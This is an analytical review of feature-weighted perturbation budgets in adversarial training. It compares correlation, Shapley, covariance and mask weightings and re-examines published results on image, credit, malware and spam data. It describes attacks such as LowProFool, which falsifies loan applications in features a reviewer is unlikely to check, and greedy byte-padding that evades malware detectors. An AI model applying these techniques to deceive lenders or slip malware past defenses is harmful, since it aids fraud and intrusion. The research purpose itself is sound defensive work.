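Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, use gradients in an attack that leaves the allowed set alone. An image consists of D numbers, and the attack may change them by 4/255 on average, which is an L1 budget. Each number also has its own cap of around 12/255, drawn at random without regard to importance. The attack takes the size of the gradient at each pixel of the original image, limits extreme values, and scales the resulting map M so that its average is 1. It then adds a reward to the loss it is trying to raise:

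λ · (1/(Db)) · Σ_i (M_i − 1)|δ_i|

Here b is the average budget, 4/255, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. (The paper uses a smooth approximation of |δ_i|.) The guidance rewards changes to pixels of above-average importance and penalizes changes to the others. Moving one unit of change from a pixel with M = 0.5 to one with M = 2 raises the sum by 1.5 without using more budget. The attack can still change the unimportant pixels as much as before if that raises the loss enough.

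Shirian and Vadaei tested the guided attack on ten robust image classifiers and compared it with three standard attacks adapted to the same limits. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify. On every classifier, the guided attack's share was between 2.52 and 17.70 percentage points higher than that of the best standard attack. The guided attack put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most sensitive tenth of the pixels, compared with about 11% for the standard attacks, which is hardly more than an even spread would put there.

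Unlike PART's experiments, these included random and reversed maps. The table gives the success rates on one model per dataset.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Gradient map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map gives between 31% and 43% of the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from concentrating the change on some pixels, whichever they are. The rest comes from choosing sensitive pixels. If sensitivity matters, the reversed map, which favors the least sensitive pixels, should do worse than a random one. It did on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the two were about equal.

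The standard attacks may have been easy to beat because they spread their changes so evenly. If the loss were linear, the strongest attack within these limits would push the most sensitive pixels to their caps and leave the others unchanged. With an average of 4/255 and caps of about 12/255, it would change about a third of the values, and the most sensitive tenth would receive about 30% of the total change. The guided attack comes close to this on CIFAR-10. Shirian and Vadaei also adapted an existing attack designed for L1 budgets to the same limits, and it works without an importance map. On the three models where they compared the two, it succeeded on 32.6%, 49.2% and 69.0% of the images, against 18.0%, 32.5% and 36.0% for the guided attack.

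More guidance isn't always better. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1, although the attack kept moving more of its change to the sensitive pixels. A gradient taken at the original image only roughly predicts what will work after many steps.

In adversarial training, steering an attack helps it find stronger perturbations within a fixed set. If the attack already found the worst perturbation in that set, steering could not improve on it. Weighting the budget by feature would still have an effect, because it changes the set of perturbations that the model is trained to withstand.

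Shirian and Vadaei attack models that are already trained and do no adversarial training. Their results support the claim that an attacker gains by perturbing the features a model is sensitive to, but don't show that training should perturb those features most, because the model's sensitivities would change as it learned from the attack.

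## Smaller budgets for features that carry the meaning

The case for large budgets on informative features depends on the original label still being correct after the perturbation. This is less certain for features more closely tied to the label. A few extra strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and training a model to keep answering "3" then teaches it the wrong label. On this view, the features that define the class should get the smallest budgets, so that training covers only changes that leave the label correct.

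### Digits that change class

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often the label changes within budgets that researchers use. They took 100 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and used an algorithm to alter each one to resemble a nearby image of a different digit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

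With a max-norm limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm changed the digit in 21% of cases and the researcher did so in 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

Robust models did badly on these images. On the algorithm's successful examples with a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new, correct digit 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with PGD at the same limit never did. Another model came with a mathematical proof that, on 87% of test images, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its decision. The proof was valid, but on the images altered by hand within that limit, the model agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time.

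Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial task, simplified here to two features. The sign of x₁, which is always −0.5 or 0.5, defines the true class. x₂ is −1 or 1, and its sign matches the class in, say, 95% of the collected records. A uniform max-norm budget of 0.99 lets the attacker reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. Training with the old labels therefore pushes the model to ignore x₁ and rely on x₂. The model then scores 95% under attack, but its prediction stays the same when the true class changes.

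Separate radii would fix this. If x₁ can move by less than 0.5 and x₂ by 0.99, a model that uses only the sign of x₁ classifies every allowed input correctly. Correlation weighting would give x₁ the larger radius, because x₁ predicts the class better. Scaling by the standard deviation would give x₁ half the radius of x₂, which works here.

In general, no simple rule can find the right radii. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts same-class inputs closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

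### Photographs at the usual limit

Perturbations can easily change a digit's label because MNIST budgets are large. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8/255, about 0.03, and there is weaker evidence that perturbations within that limit change the label.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their most robust model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the altered images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The remaining invalid images no longer clearly showed any object.

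Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and these images came from a test attack. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example from the weaker attacks used in training, a horse that looks partly like a dog after ten PGD steps. It is unknown how often this happens in training. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, inspected a few altered CIFAR-10 images and found that the labels still fit at 8/255, though some images looked mixed. At 16/255 the labels were often ambiguous, and at 32/255 they had changed completely.

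Lee and colleagues keep the uniform budget but change the loss that the training attack tries to raise. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the attack can raise it by making a ship look like an airplane. Their version moves part of the weight to the other classes. With ten classes and 0.2 of the weight moved, the correct class gets 0.8 and each of the others about 0.02. Making the ship look like an airplane then raises the loss less, and the attack tends to change pixels that all classes share.

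This raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 when combined with the TRADES and MART training methods. But clean accuracy fell, which would be unexpected if the main effect were to stop teaching the model wrong labels.

### Freezing the salient pixels

A single set of feature weights can't protect the meaning of photographs, because the object is in a different place in each one. SIP-AT, introduced in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), therefore uses a separate map for each image. The map marks the pixels that matter for classification, and the training attack is kept from changing them. PART does the reverse, lowering the budget on the unimportant pixels.

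The map M has a 1 for each value to freeze and a 0 for each value the attack may change. Redgrave and Czajka make it in two ways:

- People outline the object. The bird dataset CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 species, already came with such outlines.
- A network that has gone through standard adversarial training supplies the gradient of its output with respect to every input value. The map freezes the smallest set of values that holds at least half of the total gradient magnitude.

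If six values had gradient magnitudes of 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the total would be 20, and the map would freeze the first two. Each color channel counts separately, so a map can freeze a pixel's red value and leave its green value free.

The training perturbation becomes δ ⊙ (1 − M), so the free values keep a radius of 8/255 and the frozen ones get a radius of zero. The method appears to apply the mask after the whole attack rather than after each step. If so, the remaining changes may be weaker than those of an attack confined to the free values from the start, because the attack optimized them together with changes that the mask then deletes.

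Redgrave and Czajka argue that images contain details that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily destroy, and that ordinary adversarial training teaches models to ignore these details. Freezing the important pixels lets the model keep using some of them. They don't base the method on label change.

They trained two networks on each of three datasets, five times each, and tested them with AutoAttack at four strengths. The test attacks could change every pixel. Each cell gives percent accuracy with standard adversarial training, then with SIP-AT.

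| Dataset and network | Map | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | gradient | 74.39 → 82.34 | 62.14 → 72.40 | 49.59 → 60.15 | 28.40 → 35.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | gradient | 83.85 → 86.07 | 75.96 → 75.73 | 66.31 → 63.04 | 45.52 → 36.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | gradient | 53.98 → 58.97 | 40.75 → 42.67 | 29.83 → 29.14 | 14.76 → 11.79 |
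| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | gradient | 57.39 → 63.93 | 44.17 → 46.74 | 33.22 → 32.11 | 17.23 → 13.00 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | gradient | 34.63 → 57.21 | 22.19 → 31.68 | 13.37 → 13.67 | 4.59 → 1.64 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | human | 34.63 → 52.28 | 22.19 → 33.74 | 13.37 → 19.55 | 4.59 → 5.04 |
| Birds, DenseNet121 | gradient | 37.44 → 63.32 | 24.99 → 36.69 | 15.97 → 16.69 | 5.68 → 1.69 |
| Birds, DenseNet121 | human | 37.44 → 58.29 | 24.99 → 39.99 | 15.97 → 24.56 | 5.68 → 6.70 |

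Clean accuracy rose in every case, by more than 20 points for three of the four bird models. But with gradient maps, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell in five of six cases. The exception, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, has a weak baseline of 28.40%. Zhang and colleagues reported 41.63% under AutoAttack for standard training on the same dataset at the same limit.

A smaller uniform budget would produce roughly this pattern. To first order, a max-norm attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes. The gradient map freezes values that account for half or more of that sum, at least for the network that made the map. So, to first order, training at 8/255 with the map is no stronger than uniform training at 4/255. On CIFAR-100 and the birds, SIP-AT with gradient maps is better than standard training at 2/255, about equal at 4/255 and worse at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka report no results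 for a uniform budget of 4/255 or for a random map that freezes as many values, so their results don't show that the choice of frozen pixels matters.

Their comparison with "friendly" adversarial training adds to this doubt. That method trains on the mildest perturbations that still fool the model and needs no map. On the bird images, it beat SIP-AT with human outlines for both networks, both on unaltered images and at every attack strength, but SIP-AT did better on CIFAR-10.

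### Attacks on the frozen pixels

A model never trained against changes to its most important pixels might be vulnerable to such changes. Redgrave and Czajka did not test an attack confined to the frozen pixels, but AutoAttack could change every pixel, including those, by up to 8/255. A confined attack with the same limit could do more damage only if AutoAttack had failed to find a more harmful perturbation within that limit.

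The results at 8/255 suggest that the worry is justified for gradient maps. These maps exclude from training the values to which the map-making network is most sensitive. On DenseNet121, the bird classifier kept only 1.69% accuracy with gradient maps, compared with 6.70% with human outlines. The outlines exclude the whole bird, including parts that hardly affect the output, but leave the background in training. The gradient maps also exclude some of the background, such as a hummingbird feeder.

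A confined attack would still help show how much of the damage comes through the frozen pixels. The tests also don't cover attacks that change those pixels by more than 8/255 and leave the rest alone, like the one Zhang and colleagues designed against PART.

### Hiding a lie from a loan officer

The other argument for small budgets on important features is that an attacker is more likely to be caught changing them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* considers a bank customer who expects a rejection and puts false information in a loan application. An expert who reviews the application will look closely at income and age but hardly at the number of pets, so the customer should falsify the number of pets if that can fool the model.

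LowProFool turns this idea into an attack. For a record x and the decision t that the attacker wants, it looks for the change r that minimizes

ℓ(f_θ(x + r), t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

The first term falls as the model's output moves toward the decision t. The second penalizes changes that the expert might notice, and λ sets its strength. The entries of v are proportional to |ρ_i|, the absolute correlation between feature i and the label. A larger correlation means a larger penalty, so the attack favors changes to unimportant features. After each gradient step, LowProFool clips the record to the range of the data. At the end, it keeps the successful version with the smallest penalty.

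The penalty is a weighted L2 norm whose weights are the inverses of Erdemir and colleagues' correlation weights. For correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a budget based on this penalty would have radii in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6 instead of 6 : 3 : 1. If the gradients were equal across features, the exact L2 attack would move the features in the ratio 1 : 4 : 36 instead of 36 : 9 : 1.

The paper compares LowProFool with DeepFool, an attack from image research that looks for the smallest change needed to flip the decision. Each cell gives LowProFool first and DeepFool second.

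| Dataset | Success rate | Average L2 length | Average weighted length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 86% / 100% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club loans | 94% / 100% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool makes larger changes but puts them where the penalty is low. This shows that changing unimportant features is often enough to fool a model. No expert looked at the changes, so we don't know whether one would miss them. LowProFool minimizes the weighted length itself, and that measure uses correlation only as a stand-in for an expert's attention. The experiments also treat whole-number features as continuous, so an altered application could contain a fraction that any reviewer would spot.

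Other ways of measuring detectability are less favorable to LowProFool. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* compared it with DeepFool and another attack that has no fixed budget, and found LowProFool the easiest of the three to notice, partly because it made larger changes to features with a narrow spread. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, argue that an altered record can be detected when it no longer fits the distribution of the data. For example, a loan officer who reads only the income line may not notice that an application lists 40 pets, but an automatic check for outliers would flag it.

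Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 participants 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had been altered. Participants usually missed changes of 1/255 but noticed more than 80% of those at 8/255. The survey didn't compare changes to the bird with changes to the background, so the results don't show whether people notice changes to important features more easily.

### Wrong labels and watchful reviewers

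Dyrmishi and colleagues treat whether a perturbation changes a record's label and whether it can be detected as separate questions. For example, a small increase in stated income may leave an applicant's risk unchanged but still alert a reviewer because it doesn't fit the applicant's job or expenses. Of the 53 papers they surveyed, they count only one, on LowProFool, that explicitly examines whether an altered record looks plausible.

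The loan example also shows that a large change to a feature doesn't always make the label wrong. If a rejected applicant's income really doubles, the risk of default falls and "reject" may no longer be correct. If the applicant only claims to earn twice as much, the risk is unchanged and "reject" is still correct, however large the lie. Training on the altered record therefore doesn't teach the model anything false about that applicant. But the model can't distinguish the liar from an honest applicant with the same numbers, so learning to rely less on income makes it less accurate for honest people. Images are different because the model has to classify the picture itself, so a large enough change to the pixels can make the label wrong.

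If a perturbation can change an example's true class, the radius should be smaller than the distance at which that happens, whether or not the perturbation is noticeable. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest another remedy, removing invalid images from both training and tests.

If some features get smaller radii because reviewers would detect changes to them, the radii should depend on what reviewers check, and asking reviewers is a better guide to that than correlation. A bank that compares every stated income with a payslip can give income a small radius, even though income predicts default well, but should give a larger one to a claim that nobody verifies. This makes detection one of the attacker's costs, as in Chen and colleagues' cost classes. But if the bank approves loans automatically and nobody checks the payslips, a small radius on income leaves the model vulnerable to applicants who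 simply overstate their income.

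## Do correlation and Shapley weights train different models?

Giving important features either larger or smaller radii requires a measure of importance. Erdemir and colleagues test two, correlation with the label and Shapley values, on malware, credit and spam data. In theory, the two measures can assign completely different importance to the same feature, but in the experiments the models trained with them resisted attacks almost equally well on average.

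### Duplicated features

If a table contains the same column twice, both copies have the same correlation with the label as the original, so correlation weighting gives each the original radius. Shapley values split the credit between them. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) considers an outcome that depends on a single feature, which has variance 1 and coefficient β. The feature's Shapley value, based on how much it reduces prediction error, is β² if the features are independent. If the table contains d identical copies of the feature, each copy gets β²/d.

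Shapley weighting splits a duplicated column's credit between the copies, which weakens the training attack. Suppose a network gives each of two copies half of the original coefficient, and the radii of all other features stay the same. Under a box constraint, correlation weighting lets the attack move both copies by the full radius, which raises the loss as much as moving the original column did. Shapley weighting halves both radii, so the loss rises half as much. Under an exact L2 attack, the rise is 71% of the original with correlation weights and 35% with Shapley weights. A real attacker is no weaker, because anyone who controls the quantity behind the column changes both copies at once.

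Near-duplicate features are common, although exact duplicates are rare. EMBER's byte histogram counts how often each byte value occurs, and its byte-entropy histogram records the byte values again with the entropy around them. The spam data contain the number of followers, the number of accounts followed, and the ratio between the two.

Shapley values from a trained model don't always split evenly. If the network happens to use only copy A, SHAP gives copy A all the credit and copy B none. A budget based on these scores would then freeze copy B during training, which gives the network an easy way out. Let a and b be the coefficients of the two copies, with a fixed sum c, and let r_A and r_B be their radii at ε = 1. For a linear model, the exact L2 attack through these copies raises the loss by

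ε√(r_A²a² + r_B²b²)

If r_B is zero, training can remove the whole rise by setting a = 0 and b = c. The trained model then depends on copy B exactly as the old one depended on copy A, and is just as easy to fool. Correlation weighting prevents this because it gives both copies the same radius.

Another common score is the accuracy a model loses without a given feature. This score is zero for both copies, since each can replace the other, so a budget based on it would allow no perturbation of either. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider low scores for duplicates a distortion and reject the claim that Shapley values correct it.

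### Features that matter only together

The opposite case is exclusive or (XOR), in which the label is 1 exactly when two yes/no features differ. If the features are independent and each is "yes" in half of the records, neither is correlated with the label, so correlation weighting with a minimum score gives both the smallest radius.

Shapley values do detect these features. For a record with "yes" and "no", a perfect model outputs 1, while the average output is 0.5. Revealing the first feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, and revealing the second raises it to 1. The second feature gets the whole 0.5 increase, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on interpretable models, gives the general rule that Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved. This applies both to synergy, as in the exclusive or,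 and to redundancy, as with duplicates.

But a record with two equal answers has an output of 0 and Shapley values of −0.25 each. Half of all records are like this, so averaging before taking absolute values gives both features a score of zero, and the Shapley weights fail just as the correlation weights do. The advantage over correlation therefore depends on taking absolute values before averaging.

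Correlation can also miss a feature that matters by itself. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) simulate an outcome that is a weighted sum of squared features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Very low and very high values of a feature have the same effect, so the correlation is zero even though the outcome depends strongly on the feature. Posting frequency would be such a feature in a spam detector if spammers posted either very rarely or very often.

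In a sample, a correlation like this is almost never exactly zero. For one feature in the simulation, a straight line explained 0.43% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.07), with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.3% (correlations of about 0.03 to 0.11). Between samples at the two ends of this interval, the feature's radius under correlation weighting would differ by a factor of more than three, purely by chance.

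If the outcome is linear and the features are independent with distributions of the same shape, the correlation and the average absolute Shapley value are both proportional to the size of the feature's coefficient times its spread. If the Shapley payoff is explained variance instead of the model's output, the Shapley scores are squared, and a 6 : 3 : 1 ratio between the radii becomes 36 : 9 : 1.

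### Scores that need a trained model

Correlations are computed from the data alone, so they stay valid regardless of how training goes, while SHAP values describe one trained network. Fryer and colleagues make the same distinction between importance in the data and importance to a model.

The amount of computation Shapley values require depends on the version. Some versions refit a model on many subsets of the features, and Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of subsets needed for accurate estimates grows in proportion to the number of records. A large dataset could therefore require thousands of refits. SHAP avoids refitting by querying a single trained network, but the budget then depends on which features that network relies on. The code that Erdemir and colleagues released for the malware experiments includes both sets of scores as precomputed files, so the budget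 doesn't change if the network starts relying on different features.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. Using weights of 1/|s_i| roughly assumes that it is, since the first feature gets ten times the radius. The radii could therefore be wrong even if the Shapley values rank the features correctly.

Fryer and colleagues propose a score that could combine the advantages of both. They compute Shapley values with distance correlation as the payoff, a measure that is zero only if the features and the label are independent. The score needs no model, so it can't become outdated when the model changes, and it can pick up nonlinear and joint effects. It would still split credit among duplicate features, and a relevant feature could still score zero, because adding a feature sometimes lowers the distance correlation.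 Erdemir and colleagues didn't test this score.

### One network, three datasets

Erdemir and colleagues use the same kind of network throughout, with four fully connected layers. The first three layers use ReLU units, and the last uses a softmax to turn the outputs into class probabilities. During training, they randomly switch off 20% of the units in each of the first three layers to limit overfitting. They average the reported results over five random initializations for malware and ten each for credit and spam.

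Training perturbs the records of one class (malware, bad credit risks or spammers) but leaves 10% of them unaltered to protect clean accuracy. Erdemir and colleagues compare the methods at equal distortion, using five or six values of the average ‖δ‖₂.

### EMBER

EMBER contains 600,000 labeled Windows programs for training and 200,000 for testing. The test attacks change real malware files, and the researchers compute the 2,381 features from the results. The 9,000 altered files are in six sets.

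- Three sets come from a greedy attack, which keeps adding bytes to a file until a known model's malware score falls below a threshold or the file exceeds 5 MB. Each set has 1,000 files and a different target: a network with standard training, a network trained with ordinary L2 PGD at ε = 5, and a LightGBM model, which is an ensemble of decision trees.
- Two sets of 2,000 files have a new section of size 10,000 filled with a constant, either 169 or 0.
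- The last set, also of 2,000 files, has a new section filled with text from a harmless file, such as a Microsoft license agreement.

None of these attacks adapts to the model under test. Even the greedy files come from attacks on other models, so the results measure how well an attack on one model transfers to another.

Each cell in the table gives the defense success rate in percent, averaged over the six sets, with clean accuracy in brackets. The two covariance columns use the Mahalanobis budget, one computed from all training data and the other from benign files alone.

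| Average ‖δ‖₂ | Uniform | Correlation | Shapley | Covariance, all | Covariance, benign | Mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 82.7 (96.2) | 85.3 (96.1) | 85.2 (96.2) | 85.0 (96.3) | 85.4 (96.2) | 85.3 (96.2) |
| 1 | 83.3 (96.1) | 85.7 (96.2) | 85.5 (96.3) | 85.4 (96.3) | 85.9 (96.3) | 86.7 (96.1) |
| 6.7 | 86.3 (95.8) | 88.2 (95.9) | 88.3 (95.8) | 87.7 (96.0) | 89.0 (95.8) | 92.0 (95.7) |
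| 11 | 89.3 (95.6) | 90.0 (95.8) | 90.3 (96.0) | 89.9 (95.9) | 90.9 (95.7) | 92.9 (95.8) |
| 18 | 90.2 (95.5) | 90.5 (95.3) | 90.5 (95.3) | 90.5 (95.4) | 90.7 (95.4) | 94.8 (95.8) |
| 25 | 88.4 (95.6) | 89.7 (94.9) | 89.5 (95.5) | 88.6 (95.2) | 89.0 (95.2) | 95.8 (95.7) |

Standard training has a defense success rate of 73% and a clean accuracy of 96.6%.

Results with correlation and Shapley weights never differ by more than 0.3 points, which is within the variation reported for most of the individual results. Erdemir and colleagues also find no significant difference between the two. Results with the covariance budgets, which measure something entirely different, are within 1.3 points of the other two.

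At the smallest distortion, the mask does no better than the other weighted methods, but its advantage over the uniform budget grows to 7.4 points at ‖δ‖₂ = 25, while the other methods peak at 11 or 18 and then decline. A perturbation of length 25 spread evenly over all 2,381 features would move each by about half a standard deviation, and most of it would go to features that the test attacks never change. The mask is meant to put the whole length into the features they do change. However, the researchers drew on these same attacks when they designed the mask.

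The table's defense success rate of 90.3% for Shapley weighting at ‖δ‖₂ = 11 may be a misprint. The supplement lists evasions for each of the six attack sets, and averaging them gives 89.3%. For the other adversarially trained models, the same averages match the reported rates to within about 0.3 points. At 89.3%, Shapley is 0.6 points behind correlation at this distortion and only 0.2 points ahead of the uniform budget.

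### Evasions by attack

Models that fail on different files can have similar averages. The next table shows how many files per 1,000 evaded each model at ‖δ‖₂ = 6.7.

| Attack set | Uniform | Correlation | Shapley | Mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, against a standard network | 231.5 | 213 | 170 | 104.4 |
| Greedy, against LightGBM | 129 | 78 | 113 | 68.4 |
| Greedy, against a PGD-trained network | 333 | 304 | 302.5 | 153.4 |
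| Padding with 169 | 37.7 | 38 | 32.7 | 43.4 |
| Padding with 0 | 38 | 38 | 41.2 | 47.3 |
| Padding with text | 58.7 | 48.6 | 39.7 | 70.8 |

The model trained with Shapley weights lets through 43 fewer of the files built against the standard network than the model trained with correlation weights, but 35 more of those built against LightGBM. The results at other distortions don't support a real difference in what the two models learned, though these counts alone would suggest one.

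| Average ‖δ‖₂ | Standard network: correlation | Standard network: Shapley | LightGBM: correlation | LightGBM: Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 417.6 | 392.8 | 92.8 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 304 | 359.7 | 96.2 | 82.2 |
| 6.7 | 213 | 170 | 78 | 113 |
| 11 | 142 | 178 | 75.7 | 62 |
| 18 | 154.2 | 159.4 | 49 | 48.6 |
| 25 | 158.2 | 193.8 | 59.5 | 53.4 |

At distortion 1 and from 11 upward, correlation does better on the first set and Shapley on the second, the reverse of the result at 6.7. If the weights caused the gap at 6.7, it should not reverse at neighboring distortions. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause, though Erdemir and colleagues give no spread for individual attacks. Some of these figures may also rest on a different number of runs than the stated five. The average of five whole numbers must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, so averages of 231.5 and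 302.5 files out of 1,000 cannot come from five runs.

The mask's large advantage at 6.7 comes entirely from the greedy attacks. Although it was designed around byte padding, it lets through more files than the uniform budget in all three padding sets. Adversarial training rarely helps against padding with zeros. Only 35 of every 1,000 zero-padded files evade the standard network, and 32 of the 36 adversarially trained models let more through.

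The files built against the PGD-trained network could put the uniform budget at a disadvantage, because that network was also trained with a uniform budget. They fool the uniform model most often at 6.7, the distortion closest to their target's ε of 5. But the correlation and Shapley models also do worst against them at 6.7, so the files seem to transfer to most networks with similar training. This attack set doesn't explain most of the advantage of the two weighted budgets. Averaged over the other five sets, correlation weighting still beats the uniform budget by 0.9 to 2.7 points at every distortion except 18, where the two are equal. Shapley weighting also beats the uniform budget at every distortion except 18, where it scores 92.4% against 92.9%.

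### German credit

The German credit data describe 1,000 loan applicants, 300 of them bad risks. Erdemir and colleagues drop the categorical features that have no natural order and treat the remaining 12 of the 20 features as continuous. They test the models on 155 applications from bad risks in the test set, altered using the LowProFool attack.

| Average ‖δ‖₂ | Uniform | Correlation | Shapley | Covariance, all | Covariance, good risks |
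| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 61.3 (69.0) | 61.9 (68.3) | 61.3 (68.3) | 61.6 (69.6) | 61.9 (69.7) |
| 0.1 | 63.4 (67.7) | 64.3 (66.8) | 64.5 (67.1) | 64.2 (66.7) | 64.5 (66.7) |
| 0.3 | 66.4 (66.7) | 68.0 (66.0) | 67.6 (65.8) | 67.1 (66.5) | 69.0 (66.3) |
| 0.5 | 68.0 (66.2) | 69.4 (65.9) | 69.7 (66.5) | 69.2 (66.3) | 69.8 (66.0) |
| 0.7 | 69.6 (66.1) | 71.0 (65.6) | 71.1 (65.8) | 70.5 (66.4) | 70.3 (65.6) |
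| 1 | 70.6 (65.3) | 71.3 (64.3) | 71.3 (64.5) | 71.0 (64.9) | 71.0 (65.0) |

With standard training, the defense success rate is 60% and clean accuracy is 69.7%.

The largest difference between correlation and Shapley weighting is 0.6 percentage points, at the smallest distortion. This is less than one application out of 155, or 0.65 points. Correlation weighting beats the uniform budget by one to two and a half applications. Erdemir and colleagues state that non-uniform perturbations do better at every distortion, but Shapley weighting ties with the uniform budget at a distortion of 0.01.

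The dataset is also a weak test. Approving everyone would be right for 70% of the 1,000 applicants, and the standard network does no better, assuming the test set has the same mix. Training data must have been scarce as well. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* held back 250 records for testing, which would include about 75 bad risks. If the 155 attacked applications come from different people, Erdemir and colleagues must have held back many more records, leaving at most 145 of the 300 bad risks for training.

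They don't name the network that LowProFool attacked. In the original experiments, LowProFool fooled its target almost 95% of the time, and 86% on its weakest dataset, but here the standard network still classifies 60% of the altered applications correctly. Perhaps the attack targeted a different network here.

Erdemir and colleagues are surprised that correlation weighting isn't clearly the best defense here, since LowProFool also uses correlations. But LowProFool penalizes changes to strongly correlated features, while the defense gives those features the largest radii. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the exact L2 attacks under the two sets of weights are almost perpendicular, so the defense would train mainly against changes that LowProFool avoids. Shapley weights have the same problem to the extent that they follow the correlations.

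This mismatch should have made the correlation defense worse than the uniform one, but it didn't. One possible reason is that the training attack, as printed, only shortens its steps to fit the weighted budget and otherwise follows the gradient. The perturbations would then be concentrated on the strongly correlated features much less than the weights imply.

### Twitter spam

The spam data come from Twitter accounts that researchers attracted with decoy accounts over seven months. After preprocessing, each account has 31 numeric features. The test set contains 3,885 spammers and 4,386 legitimate users.

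Erdemir and colleagues use an attack that Ninghao Liu, Hongxia Yang and Xia Hu published in 2018. It fits a simple linear model to the detector's behavior around one account, then changes the account's features to lower the linear model's spam score. The L2 length of the change can be at most half the average distance from a spammer to the nearest legitimate user. Erdemir and colleagues apply the attack to every spammer in the test set but don't state which trained detector it targeted.

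| Average ‖δ‖₂ | Uniform | Correlation | Shapley | Covariance, all | Covariance, legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 34.4 (91.1) | 36.0 (94.0) | 35.3 (93.9) | 36.7 (93.9) | 38.3 (93.9) |
| 0.3 | 58.3 (92.6) | 65.0 (91.8) | 66.5 (91.9) | 69.4 (91.9) | 67.9 (92.0) |
| 0.5 | 82.8 (91.3) | 87.3 (91.2) | 86.1 (90.9) | 85.3 (91.1) | 86.8 (91.2) |
| 0.7 | 89.6 (91.1) | 90.7 (90.6) | 90.5 (90.5) | 89.8 (90.5) | 89.1 (90.5) |
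| 1 | 87.3 (90.5) | 92.0 (89.9) | 91.4 (89.8) | 93.3 (89.7) | 92.5 (89.8) |

Standard training has a success rate of only 17.5%, with a clean accuracy of 94.6%, so adversarial training matters far more here than on the other two datasets. Weighting also helps most here, by up to 11.1 points for the covariance budget at a distortion of 0.3. At 0.7, the covariance budget based on legitimate accounts has a success rate of 89.1%, below the uniform budget's 89.6%, although Erdemir and colleagues again claim an advantage for weighting at every distortion.

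These are also the largest gaps between correlation and Shapley weighting. Shapley is 1.5 points ahead at 0.3 and correlation is 1.2 points ahead at 0.5. The gap at 0.5 is several times the reported variation of 0.20 and 0.14 points, so chance differences between the ten runs probably don't explain it. The two weightings may well train different spam detectors, but neither is consistently better.

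### Equal distortion, unequal accuracy

A small error in matching the distortion could also produce gaps of this size, because the average lengths are only approximately equal and the results on the spam data are very sensitive to them. With correlation weights, the defense success rate rises from 65.0% to 87.3% as the average length goes from 0.3 to 0.5, or about 1.1 points for every 0.01. If the average length was 0.313 for the Shapley models and 0.300 for the correlation models, the difference would account for the whole 1.5-point gap. The uniform budget's 6.7-point deficit against correlation weighting is harder to explain this way, because the mismatch would have to be nearly 20%.

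Models compared at the same distortion can also differ in how many honest users they wrongly flag. Defense success counts only altered records from the class that the model should catch, so a model can raise it by flagging more records in general. Erdemir and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for these models, but clean accuracy gives some indication. Correlation weighting gives lower clean accuracy than a uniform budget at every distortion on the credit data, and at every distortion from 0.3 upward on the spam data.

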